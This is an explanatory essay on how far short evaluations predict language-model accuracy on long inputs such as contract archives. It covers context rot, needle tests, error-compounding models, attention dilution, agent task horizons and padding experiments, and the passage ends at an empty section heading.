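# Predicting AI Performance on Long Inputs from Short Evaluations

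## Why short tests are used to judge work on long inputs

Developers and customers mostly test language models on short inputs with known answers, such as a question with a page of background, or a single contract. People then use the same models on codebases, books, case files and archives that can be hundreds of times longer. How well does the error rate on short inputs predict the error rate on long ones?

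Suppose a law firm wants a model to review contracts. Its lawyers test the model on 100 contracts of 20 clauses each. For every clause, the model must identify who owes what to whom, and by when. The lawyers have read all the contracts, so they can mark each answer right or wrong, and they find that the model gets 1 clause in 100 wrong. The firm then buys another company and gives the model that company's contract archive, which contains 2,000 clauses, as a single input with the same instructions. The firm now needs to estimate how many of the 2,000 answers will be wrong.

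The model made 20 mistakes on the 100 test contracts, which contained 2,000 clauses in total, so the obvious guess for a single input of 2,000 clauses is also 20. This guess assumes that the model handles a clause as well among 1,999 others as among 19. The firm has no evidence for this, since its model never saw more than 20 clauses at once during the test.

### What a model can take in

A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average a little shorter than an English word. A short word like "cat" may be one token, while a long word breaks into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words, so a 140-word clause is roughly 200 tokens. Input length (L) is the number of tokens a user gives the model. L is about 4,000 for one of the firm's test contracts and about 400,000 for the archive.

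The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens could not take the whole archive at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and notes that it has to hold both the input and the model's answer.

By late 2026, context windows of about a million tokens had become normal. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for each of its four current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the small and cheap Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill at most 922,000. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared by the input, intermediate reasoning and answer, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026).

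The firm's archive would fill less than half of any of these models' context windows. It is roughly 600 to 1,000 pages long, depending on the conversion used. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google equates a million tokens with up to 1,500 pages, while Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

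### Why a large window does not establish accuracy

A model's context window limits only how long an input it will accept. Anthropic's software returns an error message if a request is too long, but a request that fits can still get a bad answer. Anthropic tells customers that accuracy falls as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot".

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) measured the decline in 26 models on tasks that ran from 8,000 to a million tokens. The models' combined scores were on average 24.3% lower over all lengths than over lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The study cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window, so part of this drop may reflect small windows rather than poor reading. But one of the score's three components comes from tasks whose length the study did not vary. That component is the same in both scores, which masks some of the decline.

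Results also varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.6, which accepts a million tokens, lost 8.5%, the least of any model in the study, while the Chinese model GLM-4.7, with its reasoning mode off, lost 60.5%. The same model could also do much better on one task than another. When the range of input lengths extended to a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples in the input, but its score for retrieving passages fell from 85 to 50. These models are older than the ones now on sale, so the figures don't show how accurate Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra would be on the archive. They do show that the size of a model's context window isn't enough to establish how accurate it will be on long inputs. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models and similarly found that the effective context length, meaning the longest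 input at which a model still meets a stated accuracy standard, was usually shorter than the length its developer claimed.

People who use a model through a chat product may not get its whole context window. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts a million tokens through Anthropic's API but only 500,000 in chat, according to Anthropic's help page. Chat software can also drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones. Simons reports complaints that Gemini chats forget things long before they reach the advertised million tokens. These complaints are anecdotes, and users can't easily tell whether the model read the text badly or the software never passed it on.

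### Counting items and mistakes

Item count (N) is the number of facts, clauses or steps that a model must handle correctly to do the task. N is 20 for each contract in the firm's test and 2,000 for the archive. N and L both grow a hundredfold in this case, but they do not always grow together. If the firm wants to know when one lease ends, N is 1 even though L is still 400,000. If it wants to know whether any two clauses contradict each other, every pair of clauses is an item. A contract of 20 clauses has 190 pairs and the archive has 1,999,000, so N grows more than ten-thousandfold when length grows a hundredfold.

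The per-item error rate is the chance of a mistake on one item. With 20 mistakes on 2,000 clauses, the model's rate in the test was 1%. The flawless rate is the share of whole inputs that a model processes without a mistake. If the 20 mistakes fell in 18 of the 100 contracts, the flawless rate was 82%. Which number matters depends on the job. A firm that wants a rough picture of its obligations can tolerate a few wrong dates, but for a firm that has to certify that it owes nothing to a certain creditor, one mistake anywhere in the archive may invalidate the result.

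Both rates depend on somebody noticing the mistakes. Recall is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds: a lawyer who spots 15 out of 20 has a recall of 75%. (Papers on long inputs often use the same word for a model's ability to retrieve a fact from its input, which is a different quantity.)

### Why evaluators keep tests short

Counting a model's mistakes requires knowing the right answers, which are expensive to find in a long document. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer needs 11 minutes to read one of the test contracts and almost 19 hours to read the archive. Giving the model the archive is cheap by comparison, at $3.20, because Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2.

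Long inputs also make it harder to collect a large sample. The 100 contracts gave the firm 100 observations of whether a whole contract came out flawless, but an archive gives it only one observation. To estimate a flawless rate for archives from a sample of 100, lawyers would have to read 28 million words.

Chen and colleagues built a test from real documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. They judged that having people write all the questions and answers would be too expensive and demand too much concentration at the longest lengths. Instead, five language models drafted the questions, answers and reasoning, and people checked the drafts. Two annotators then reviewed each answer independently, and an expert settled the doubtful cases. The annotators also checked answers from five models for anything the reference answer had left out, because models were better at proposing items and people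 were more reliable at judging them. In an audit of 300 of the 1,500 questions, 97.3% had fully correct answers, though the audit could well have missed items that the models and annotators had all overlooked.

Some answers are hard to mark even after somebody has read the document. Huang and colleagues left open-ended summaries out of their test for this reason. Counting the words a summary shares with a reference summary measures its quality poorly. If another language model does the marking, the scores depend on which version of that model is used.

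A poor measure can hide the effect of length. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. ROUGE, the standard word-overlap score, moved by less than two points, while a score based on checking the summary claim by claim rose a good deal. The rise was presumably because the shorter inputs were truncated documents and the longer ones included more of the story.

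Developers also want to rerun their tests on every new version of a model, which favours compact tests that a program can mark. Huang and colleagues limited their test to 6,438 questions so that others could repeat all of it. They also supply a reduced version, which stops at 128,000 tokens, for quick checks during development, but they warn against using it in place of the full test.

In a needle test, a popular design, a model must find one or more facts that the tester has placed in a long, irrelevant text. The firm could insert the sentence "The Leeds warehouse lease ends on 4 March 2031" into 400,000 tokens of old newspaper articles and ask the model when the lease ends. Nobody has to read the articles, because the tester wrote the answer. Yen and colleagues point out that the tester can make the text any length and put the inserted facts anywhere in it.

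However, a needle test makes the input longer without giving the model much more to do. L can rise to a million while N stays at 1 or another small number, whereas the archive review raises both. Yen and colleagues examined 59 models from 2024 and earlier. Most had perfect scores on the simplest needle test, but scores on artificial tests of this type did not reliably predict how the models did on more realistic long-input tasks. In 2025, Chroma, which sells software for searching documents and so has some commercial interest in the results, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It found that performance grew less reliable as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks, although such models score almost perfectly on needle tests.

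### Two extrapolations

When the firm predicts 20 mistakes in the archive, it extrapolates from short inputs to long ones. Many uses of AI also require extrapolating from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. Either kind of extrapolation can occur without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

If the acquired company had kept a trustworthy database of every obligation and date, the firm could easily check the model's 2,000 answers against it by computer, even though the input is long. Answers about a short input can be hard to check. If the firm gave the model one 20-clause contract and asked whether a court would enforce an unusual penalty clause, experienced lawyers might disagree about the answer, and nobody could mark it with confidence until a court ruled.

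In practice, answers about longer inputs tend to be harder to check. A firm gives a model an archive of 2,000 clauses because it does not want to pay lawyers to read them. If lawyers had already read them all carefully, they could check the model's answers, but the firm would have much less use for the model. People also ask different questions about long documents. A lawyer may want a date from a single contract, but is more likely to want a summary or a list of contradictions from an archive. Checking that the list is complete would require comparing about two million pairs of clauses, which nobody is going to do.

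The way researchers build tests adds to the problem. Huang and colleagues included only tasks that a program could score. Some of their more realistic tasks would not have made sense if lengthened or shortened, so they scored those only at their original lengths. Their measurements of how performance declines with length therefore come from tasks that have definite answers and still make sense at other lengths, which leaves out tasks such as summarizing an archive that meet neither condition.

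When both extrapolations occur at once, the firm can have trouble telling whether its prediction was right. Suppose it expected 20 mistakes in the model's work on the archive, and its lawyers report five. The model may have done better than expected, or the lawyers may have missed some mistakes. Five reported mistakes are also what one would expect if the model made 20 and the lawyers caught 25% of them, or if it made 100 and they caught 5%. The original figure of 1% has the same weakness, since it counts only the mistakes that the lawyers noticed in the short contracts. Unless the firm can estimate the share of mistakes its lawyers catch at both lengths, it cannot tell whether the model's error rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

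## What theory predicts when a short task becomes a long one

The simplest model of error gives every item the same chance of going wrong, whatever happens to the others. Suppose the law firm moves to a better AI model with a per-item error rate, e, of 0.5%. The chance that it gets any one clause right is 1 − e, or 99.5%. If a mistake on one clause has no bearing on the next, the chance that all N clauses come out right is 1 − e multiplied by itself N times:

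flawless rate = (1 − e)^N

This is about 90% for a contract of 20 clauses and about 0.004%, or one archive in 23,000, for the archive of 2,000 clauses. The expected number of errors is eN, or 0.1 per contract and 10 per archive.

The formula for expected errors assumes only that the average error rate stays the same, while the formula for the flawless rate also assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster, a few archives can contain most of them, so more archives are flawless than the formula predicts, even when the average is still ten errors per archive.

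In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the flawless-rate formula to find how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to a chosen level s. That length is ln(s)/ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate per clause. With e at 0.5%, the firm's model has an even chance of a flawless result at 138 clauses. Halving e to 0.25% doubles that length to 277 clauses, though the firm would barely notice the improvement from 99.5% to 99.75% on its short test. Scoring only whole inputs can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

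### Short tests fit more than one model of error

Now suppose that the model never makes an error in half the contracts, perhaps because they follow a standard template, and gets 1% of clauses wrong in the other half. The average error rate is still 0.5%. The flawless rate for 20-clause contracts is the average of 100% and 82%, or about 91%, compared with 90% when every clause has the same risk of error. The firm would have to test about 36,000 contracts to have a good chance of telling these two rates apart.

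At 2,000 clauses, the predictions differ widely in the share of archives that are flawless. If half of all archives follow the template throughout, those archives have no errors and nearly all the rest have at least one, so about 50% are flawless instead of almost none. The expected number of errors per archive is ten in both cases, but with the template, half the archives have zero errors and the other half average 20.

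This only works if each archive contains only one kind of contract. An archive with an even mix of the two has 1,000 risky clauses, so its chance of being flawless is 0.99^1,000, again about 0.004%. The firm would therefore need to know what makes a contract risky and whether all of the acquired company's contracts have that feature.

Running the model several times on each short contract would help show whether every clause carries the same risk or some contracts are safe. Ten runs on a 20-clause contract give the model 200 chances to make a mistake. If every clause carries the same risk, 37% of contracts should have no mistakes in any of the ten runs. If half the contracts are safe, the figure should be 57%, and a test of 100 contracts would almost always reveal a difference that large. This works only if the runs are independent.

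### What a perfect score leaves open

A perfect test score is compatible with many errors in the archive. If e were 1%, the chance of getting 300 clauses right in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 clauses therefore rules out error rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out a rate just below that, which would produce about 20 errors in the archive.

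The limit falls slowly as the test gets larger. After n correct answers and no mistakes, it is about 3/n. Suppose the firm wants 95% confidence that an archive has at least a 90% chance of being flawless. Under the independent-error model, e would have to be below about 0.005%, and to show that, the firm would need some 57,000 correct answers in a row. A lawyer would take more than 500 hours to read that many clauses.

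Even the 1% limit assumes that the 300 clauses are independent observations. At 20 clauses per contract, they come from only 15 contracts. If the model tends to misread whole contracts rather than single clauses, the firm has closer to 15 observations, and finding no errors in 15 contracts is compatible with errors in up to 18% of contracts.

### Errors that compound as a model writes

The best-known use of the independent-error model is Yann LeCun's argument that models that produce one token after another cannot be reliable over long answers. His seminar slides, as quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, give the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is now the chance of error per token. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he explains that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set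 of reasonable ones, so the chance of staying inside it falls exponentially. LeCun calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

Tokens are much smaller than clauses, so the formula predicts frequent errors even in short outputs. With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that n is the length of the output and that the length of the input does not appear in the formula. If the firm asks when one lease ends, LeCun's argument predicts the same chance of error whether the input is 4,000 tokens or 400,000. In the full review, however, the output grows with the archive. At 30 tokens per answer, 2,000 answers take 60,000 tokens, and a 50% chance of getting them all right requires an error rate of about one token in 87,000.

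Miranda lists three assumptions behind the argument: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The prediction is very different if the model can recover. Suppose a model that is on course has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, and one that is off course has a 10% chance of returning. Its chance of being on course then levels off at about 91%, however long the task. But recovery helps the firm only if the model also corrects the wrong answers it has already written down.

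*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recovers from errors by voting on each step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used a separate model call for each move and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With a 1% error rate per call, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without error, and a lead of four would give about 99%. The system completed the task without a mistake.

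Voting works when errors vary from call to call. If a model misreads an unusual indemnity clause the same way every time, the wrong answer wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues also kept each call short by including only the information needed for one move. The firm could do the same by sending clauses one at a time, but then the model couldn't catch contradictions between clauses.

The error rate may also rise as the work goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The researchers then rewrote the history of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was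 still lower than at the start, and it dropped further as they added errors. Models that reason at length before answering did not become less accurate after seeing earlier mistakes, so the effect of those mistakes may matter little for the leading models of 2026.

### When only a few tokens carry the risk

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the idea that every token is equally risky. Most tokens in a text follow from grammar or from what the text has already established. A minority, which they call key tokens, depend on distant context or outside knowledge, such as a factual claim or a "not". They replace LeCun's single error rate with two:

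chance of a correct output ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended meaningfully on distant context.

If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, k grows in proportion to n and the chance of a correct output still decays exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. The optimistic conclusion depends on a further hypothesis, that k grows more slowly than n or stops growing. The table shows how much this hypothesis changes the result, assuming a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the others. In every row, the chance of a correct output at 1,000 tokens is 40%.

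| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in 1,000 | Key tokens in 100,000 | Chance that 100,000 tokens are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 90 | 9,000 | Almost 0% |
| With the square root of length | 90 | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 90 | 150 | 22% |
| Not at all | 90 | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable" in one place, which would put them in the first row, but argue for the other three rows elsewhere. The model must also make almost no errors on the other tokens. An error rate of 0.001% on 91,000 of them would by itself reduce the chance of a correct output to 40%. The paper acknowledges that nobody had measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, so it offers a plausible alternative to LeCun's formula but doesn't establish which formula is correct.

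In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) accept that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. They also reexamine results that others had cited as evidence of exponential decay, and conclude that accuracy in those studies fell more with factors such as the number of facts involved or the time a person would need than with the number of tokens.

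The archive review is one of the hard cases because each clause requires at least one difficult decision. With 100 times as many clauses, there are about 100 times as many of these decisions, and the two-rate formula reduces to (1 − e)^N. For the question about a single lease, the number of key tokens hardly changes, so the formula predicts almost no decline.

### Attention dilution

All these formulas take the error rate on a difficult item as given, but attention dilution is a reason to expect that rate to rise with input length.

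A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each token in the input contributes to the next step of the computation. A head scores every token, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so that the shares add up to 100%. This calculation is known as softmax. Suppose one token holds the answer, and let r be the average weight of the other tokens relative to it, before the division. The target competes with L − 1 others, so its share of attention is:

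share = 1/(1 + (L − 1)r)

If r is 0.00001, the target gets 96% of the attention in a 4,000-token contract but only 20% in a 400,000-token archive. If r is ten times smaller, the target gets 71% in the archive. The effect of length therefore depends on how much more attention the head gives to the target than to each of the other tokens.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if scores stay within fixed limits, every token's share of attention must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/L. The proof doesn't establish the length at which this starts to cause mistakes. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they found that the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 on an input of about 4,000 tokens, and reached 14.8 in one head. In an input of 400,000 tokens, a head with the average gap could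 give a single token at most 0.07% of its attention, while a head with the largest gap could give it up to 87%.

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) derived the share formula for a tiny model with one attention head and tested it by experiment. They trained the model on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed distance back. When the target was the previous token, accuracy fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48. A version of the formula with two fitted constants accounted for 91–94% of the variation in the inverse of the target's share. The fit is good, but with a model this small and inputs this short, the result shows only that the mechanism can work as described.

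*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) gives a crude account of how attention affects accuracy. It assumes that evidence receives attention in proportion to its share of the text, and that the chance of success follows that share. For a question that needs k pieces of evidence, the chance is then proportional to the share raised to the power k. Doubling the input halves the chance for one piece of evidence and quarters it for two. This would explain why added text lowers accuracy more on questions that combine several facts, but it overstates the drop if a model can give the evidence less attention and still answer correctly.

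Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer text. In 126,473 trials on five small models, Liu measured the model's attention on that statement and the probability it gave to the right number. One model did about as well as with no added text until attention fell to roughly 35%, about half its usual level, and then got worse quickly. Attention on the statement explained 35–58% of the variation in how much the added text hurt performance, while input length explained 2–8%.

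Accuracy depended heavily on the content of the filler. A 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at 96–100% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the filler was similar statements about secret codes.

That fall makes the case for dilution look stronger than it is, because some of the similar statements gave the river a different code and nothing in the text indicated which code was correct. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such a conflict, accuracy was 97–100%, and attention explained only 2–10% of the much smaller losses. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict, so the experiment can't show whether thousands of similar but compatible statements would cause trouble. The firm's archive has both kinds of text, with hundreds of similar leases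 and amendments that change the end date of an earlier lease.

Changes to the model's design can reduce dilution. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) found that dilution is an important bottleneck for models in which every token competes for attention, and that other designs differ in how much dilution affects them. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers two remedies. One shortlists the most relevant documents before computing attention. The other multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's size, which shrinks r as L rises. If the target's score is far enough above the others, (L − 1)r then stops growing.

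If dilution or anything else makes the per-item error rate depend on length, the firm has to replace e with e(L). If the rate rose from 0.5% at 4,000 tokens to 2% at 400,000, the archive would contain 40 errors instead of 10. Neither the theories above nor a test at a single length can give e(L) for a particular model and task.

### The half-life of an agent's task

A similar debate concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The research organization METR gave agents a range of software and reasoning tasks and timed people on the same tasks. Its study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated each agent's 50% horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent completes half the time.

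The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks. This is the independent-error model with minutes in place of clauses, and it describes an agent that must complete a series of subtasks and can't recover from failing one.

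Ord's durations can't be converted into input lengths. A one-line request can require ten hours of work, and a person with a search function may need only two minutes to answer a question about a 400,000-token archive.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change over time. For every agent, the best fit had a risk that declined as the task went on. Compared with the constant-hazard model, a declining risk implies more success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones.

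Ord also warned against using such curves to estimate horizons at high reliability. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that risk may only appear to decline, for the same reason that the firm's short test couldn't distinguish uniform risk from a mixture. Suppose each task has a constant risk per minute, but some tasks are riskier than others. The risky tasks account for most of the early failures, and the long tasks that agents complete are mostly safe ones, so risk seems to fall with time in the combined curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proved that a mixture of constant risks can exactly reproduce METR's type of curve when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. When the ratio is below a quarter, risks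 that rise or fall within each task can also reproduce it exactly.

Reading the curve as risk over time also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 when the same task continued to step 48. In three further experiments, one on a different model, the models also did worse on the early steps when the task was longer.

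The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause of the higher error rate, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. They also led the model to write longer reasoning, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the longer lists from that of the longer reasoning. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. In practice, someone would first have to check that the result of step 24 was correct.

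## Experiments that change only the length of the input

To find out whether length itself causes errors, researchers add irrelevant text (padding) while keeping the question and its evidence the same. L rises while N stays constant. The law firm could put 50 pages of Shakespeare in front of one of its 20-clause test contracts and ask the same 20 questions. If the model made more mistakes, the contract couldn't be the reason, because it would be unchanged.

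*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) introduced FLenQA, an early test of this kind. Each true-or-false question depends on two facts in separate paragraphs. For example, the model reads in one paragraph that Ethan is in John's living room and in another that the room has a marble floor, and must decide whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. Levy and colleagues padded 300 such questions from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000 and gave them to five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%. The correct answer was "true" for half the questions, so guessing would score 50%, and the models' average lead over guessing fell from 42 percentage points to 18.

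In one version, the padding was more copies of the two key paragraphs, so the model had nothing to search for. Accuracy still fell with length. Some of the new errors were refusals to answer, which counted as wrong, and some models answered "false" more often as the input grew.

These models are old, and 3,000 tokens is now a short input. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that training Microsoft's Phi-4 to reason before answering raised its FLenQA score significantly, to above GPT-4o's.

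### When the model can find the evidence

When a question is padded with extra text, a model may get it wrong because it fails to find the evidence, or because it finds the evidence but uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the second cause. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of padding between them. The tasks were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions, short programming problems, and adding three variables from a list of 50.

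To check whether the model could retrieve the evidence and the question, they asked it in a separate run to recite both, and counted any departure from the exact text as a failure. They ran this check only on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a version of Claude Sonnet, sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

With essays as padding, Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice questions correctly at 30,000 tokens, the same share as with no padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63% to 39%. Guessing would score 25%. Mistral recited 99% of the variable lists, but its accuracy at adding the variables fell from 68% to 2%. However, Mistral's recitation score on the multiple-choice questions fell by 29 percentage points.

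The paper's headline range for the declines, 13.9% to 85%, is in percentage points and excludes some smaller drops, such as Llama's 5.4-point drop on maths with 7,500 tokens of padding.

Du and colleagues then removed possible causes of the decline. They replaced the essays with spaces, which contain nothing to distract a model. In another version, they masked the padding so the model could not attend to it. They also moved the spaces in front of the evidence, so that the evidence came right before the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points, first for Llama and then for Mistral.

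| Padding | Adding variables | Maths | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85 / 66 | 12 / 34 | 24 / 20 | 48 / 35 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 48 / 28 | 7 / 30 | 20 / 14 | 32 / 11 |
| Masked text between evidence and question | 50 / 34 | 20 / 15 | 21 / 12 | 50 / 8 |
| Spaces before the evidence | 20 / 17 | 7 / 8 | 19 / 10 | 18 / 10 |

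The average drop was 41 points with essays, 24 with spaces in the same place and 14 with spaces before the evidence. The content of the padding and the distance between evidence and question therefore both seem to matter, but neither explains the whole decline. Attention dilution can't explain the whole decline either, since masked text receives no attention and the average drop with masking was still 26 points. Du and colleagues relate their results to earlier work that attributes the problem to models being trained more on some positions in the input than on others. They ran each experiment once, so small differences in the table may be noise.

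The commercial models lost much less when the padding was spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o still added variables perfectly and lost one to seven points on the other tasks. Gemini improved by six points on maths and lost two to four on multiple choice and programming. Claude's multiple-choice score, however, fell from 82% to 15%. That is worse than guessing, so many of its answers were probably refusals or in the wrong format.

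These results can be reconciled with Liu's finding that neutral filler did a small model almost no harm, if long inputs harm reasoning more than copying. The model Liu tested only had to repeat a number from the text. The models in Du's experiment could mostly repeat text too, but failed when they had to use it to calculate or choose.

If length is the problem, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant text, then gave them only the copy and the question in a fresh prompt. This raised Mistral's maths score with 26,250 tokens of essays as padding from 36% to 67%, close to the 71% it scored without padding. GPT-4o gained at most four points on a standard test in which it had to pick out the relevant documents itself. The law firm could use this method to find when one lease ends. It would help little with the full review, because every clause in the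 archive is relevant, so the copy would be as long as the original.

### Word overlap and distractors

Many needle tests use the same words in the question and the needle, so a model can succeed by matching words. Modarressi and colleagues removed most of this help in their 2025 test, NoLiMa. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum, which is in Helsinki. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes the results for 13 models. The models did well on inputs below 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens 11 of them fell below half of their short-input scores. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

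About 72% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, such as where the museum is, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge as well as the lack of word overlap. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) separated the two by using eight needles that all answered the same question directly but varied in how similar their wording was to the question's. Models generally did well on all eight in short inputs, but as the input grew, accuracy fell faster for needles with less similar wording. A short test could therefore give the same score for "The lease ends on 4 March 2031" and "The tenant shall vacate on 4 March 2031", even if the model would miss the second more often in an archive.

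Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one of its distractors gave the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The whole experiment took 194,480 model calls but used only two questions, one for each kind of background text, so its estimate of how much distractors lower accuracy is less reliable than its finding that they do.

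Padding on the same subject as the evidence isn't always worse than unrelated text. Levy and colleagues found that extracts from books lowered most models' performance more than paragraphs from other FLenQA questions did. They had removed any paragraph that mentioned the same people or places, so none of the padding looked like another possible answer. In Chroma's tests, a needle was harder to find among essays when it matched their subject, but matching the subject made little difference among scientific papers.

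### Repeats on models of 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy with padding, though often much less than older models. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before 400 Olympiad-level maths problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 82.8% to 80.3%, Kimi K2 Thinking from 74.8% to 70.8%, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 73.8% to 64.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Gemini's score stayed at 89.6%, while gpt-oss-120b dropped from 78.3% to 57.6%.

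All five models in the study reasoned less when the input included the plays. On the maths problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 11,876 tokens of reasoning with the plays and 24,180 without them. On easier problems, Rodionov and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner than usual, but then did much less checking. When they cut the last 64 tokens from its reasoning and had it continue, it stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without padding and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding.

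Less checking matters little on easy problems, and accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard ones. A short test made up of easy questions could therefore miss the decline, because a model could keep its score on those at any length and still get worse at the hard clauses. Even when asked for maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote about half as much reasoning with the plays in its input as without them.

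*General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lose accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens on a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa and on BABILong. BABILong, a 2024 test, scatters the facts of a simple story through a long text and asks questions that depend on one or more of them. Both models made the least use of evidence in the middle of the input. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the effect in the best models of late 2026 is unknown.

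### Length or item count?

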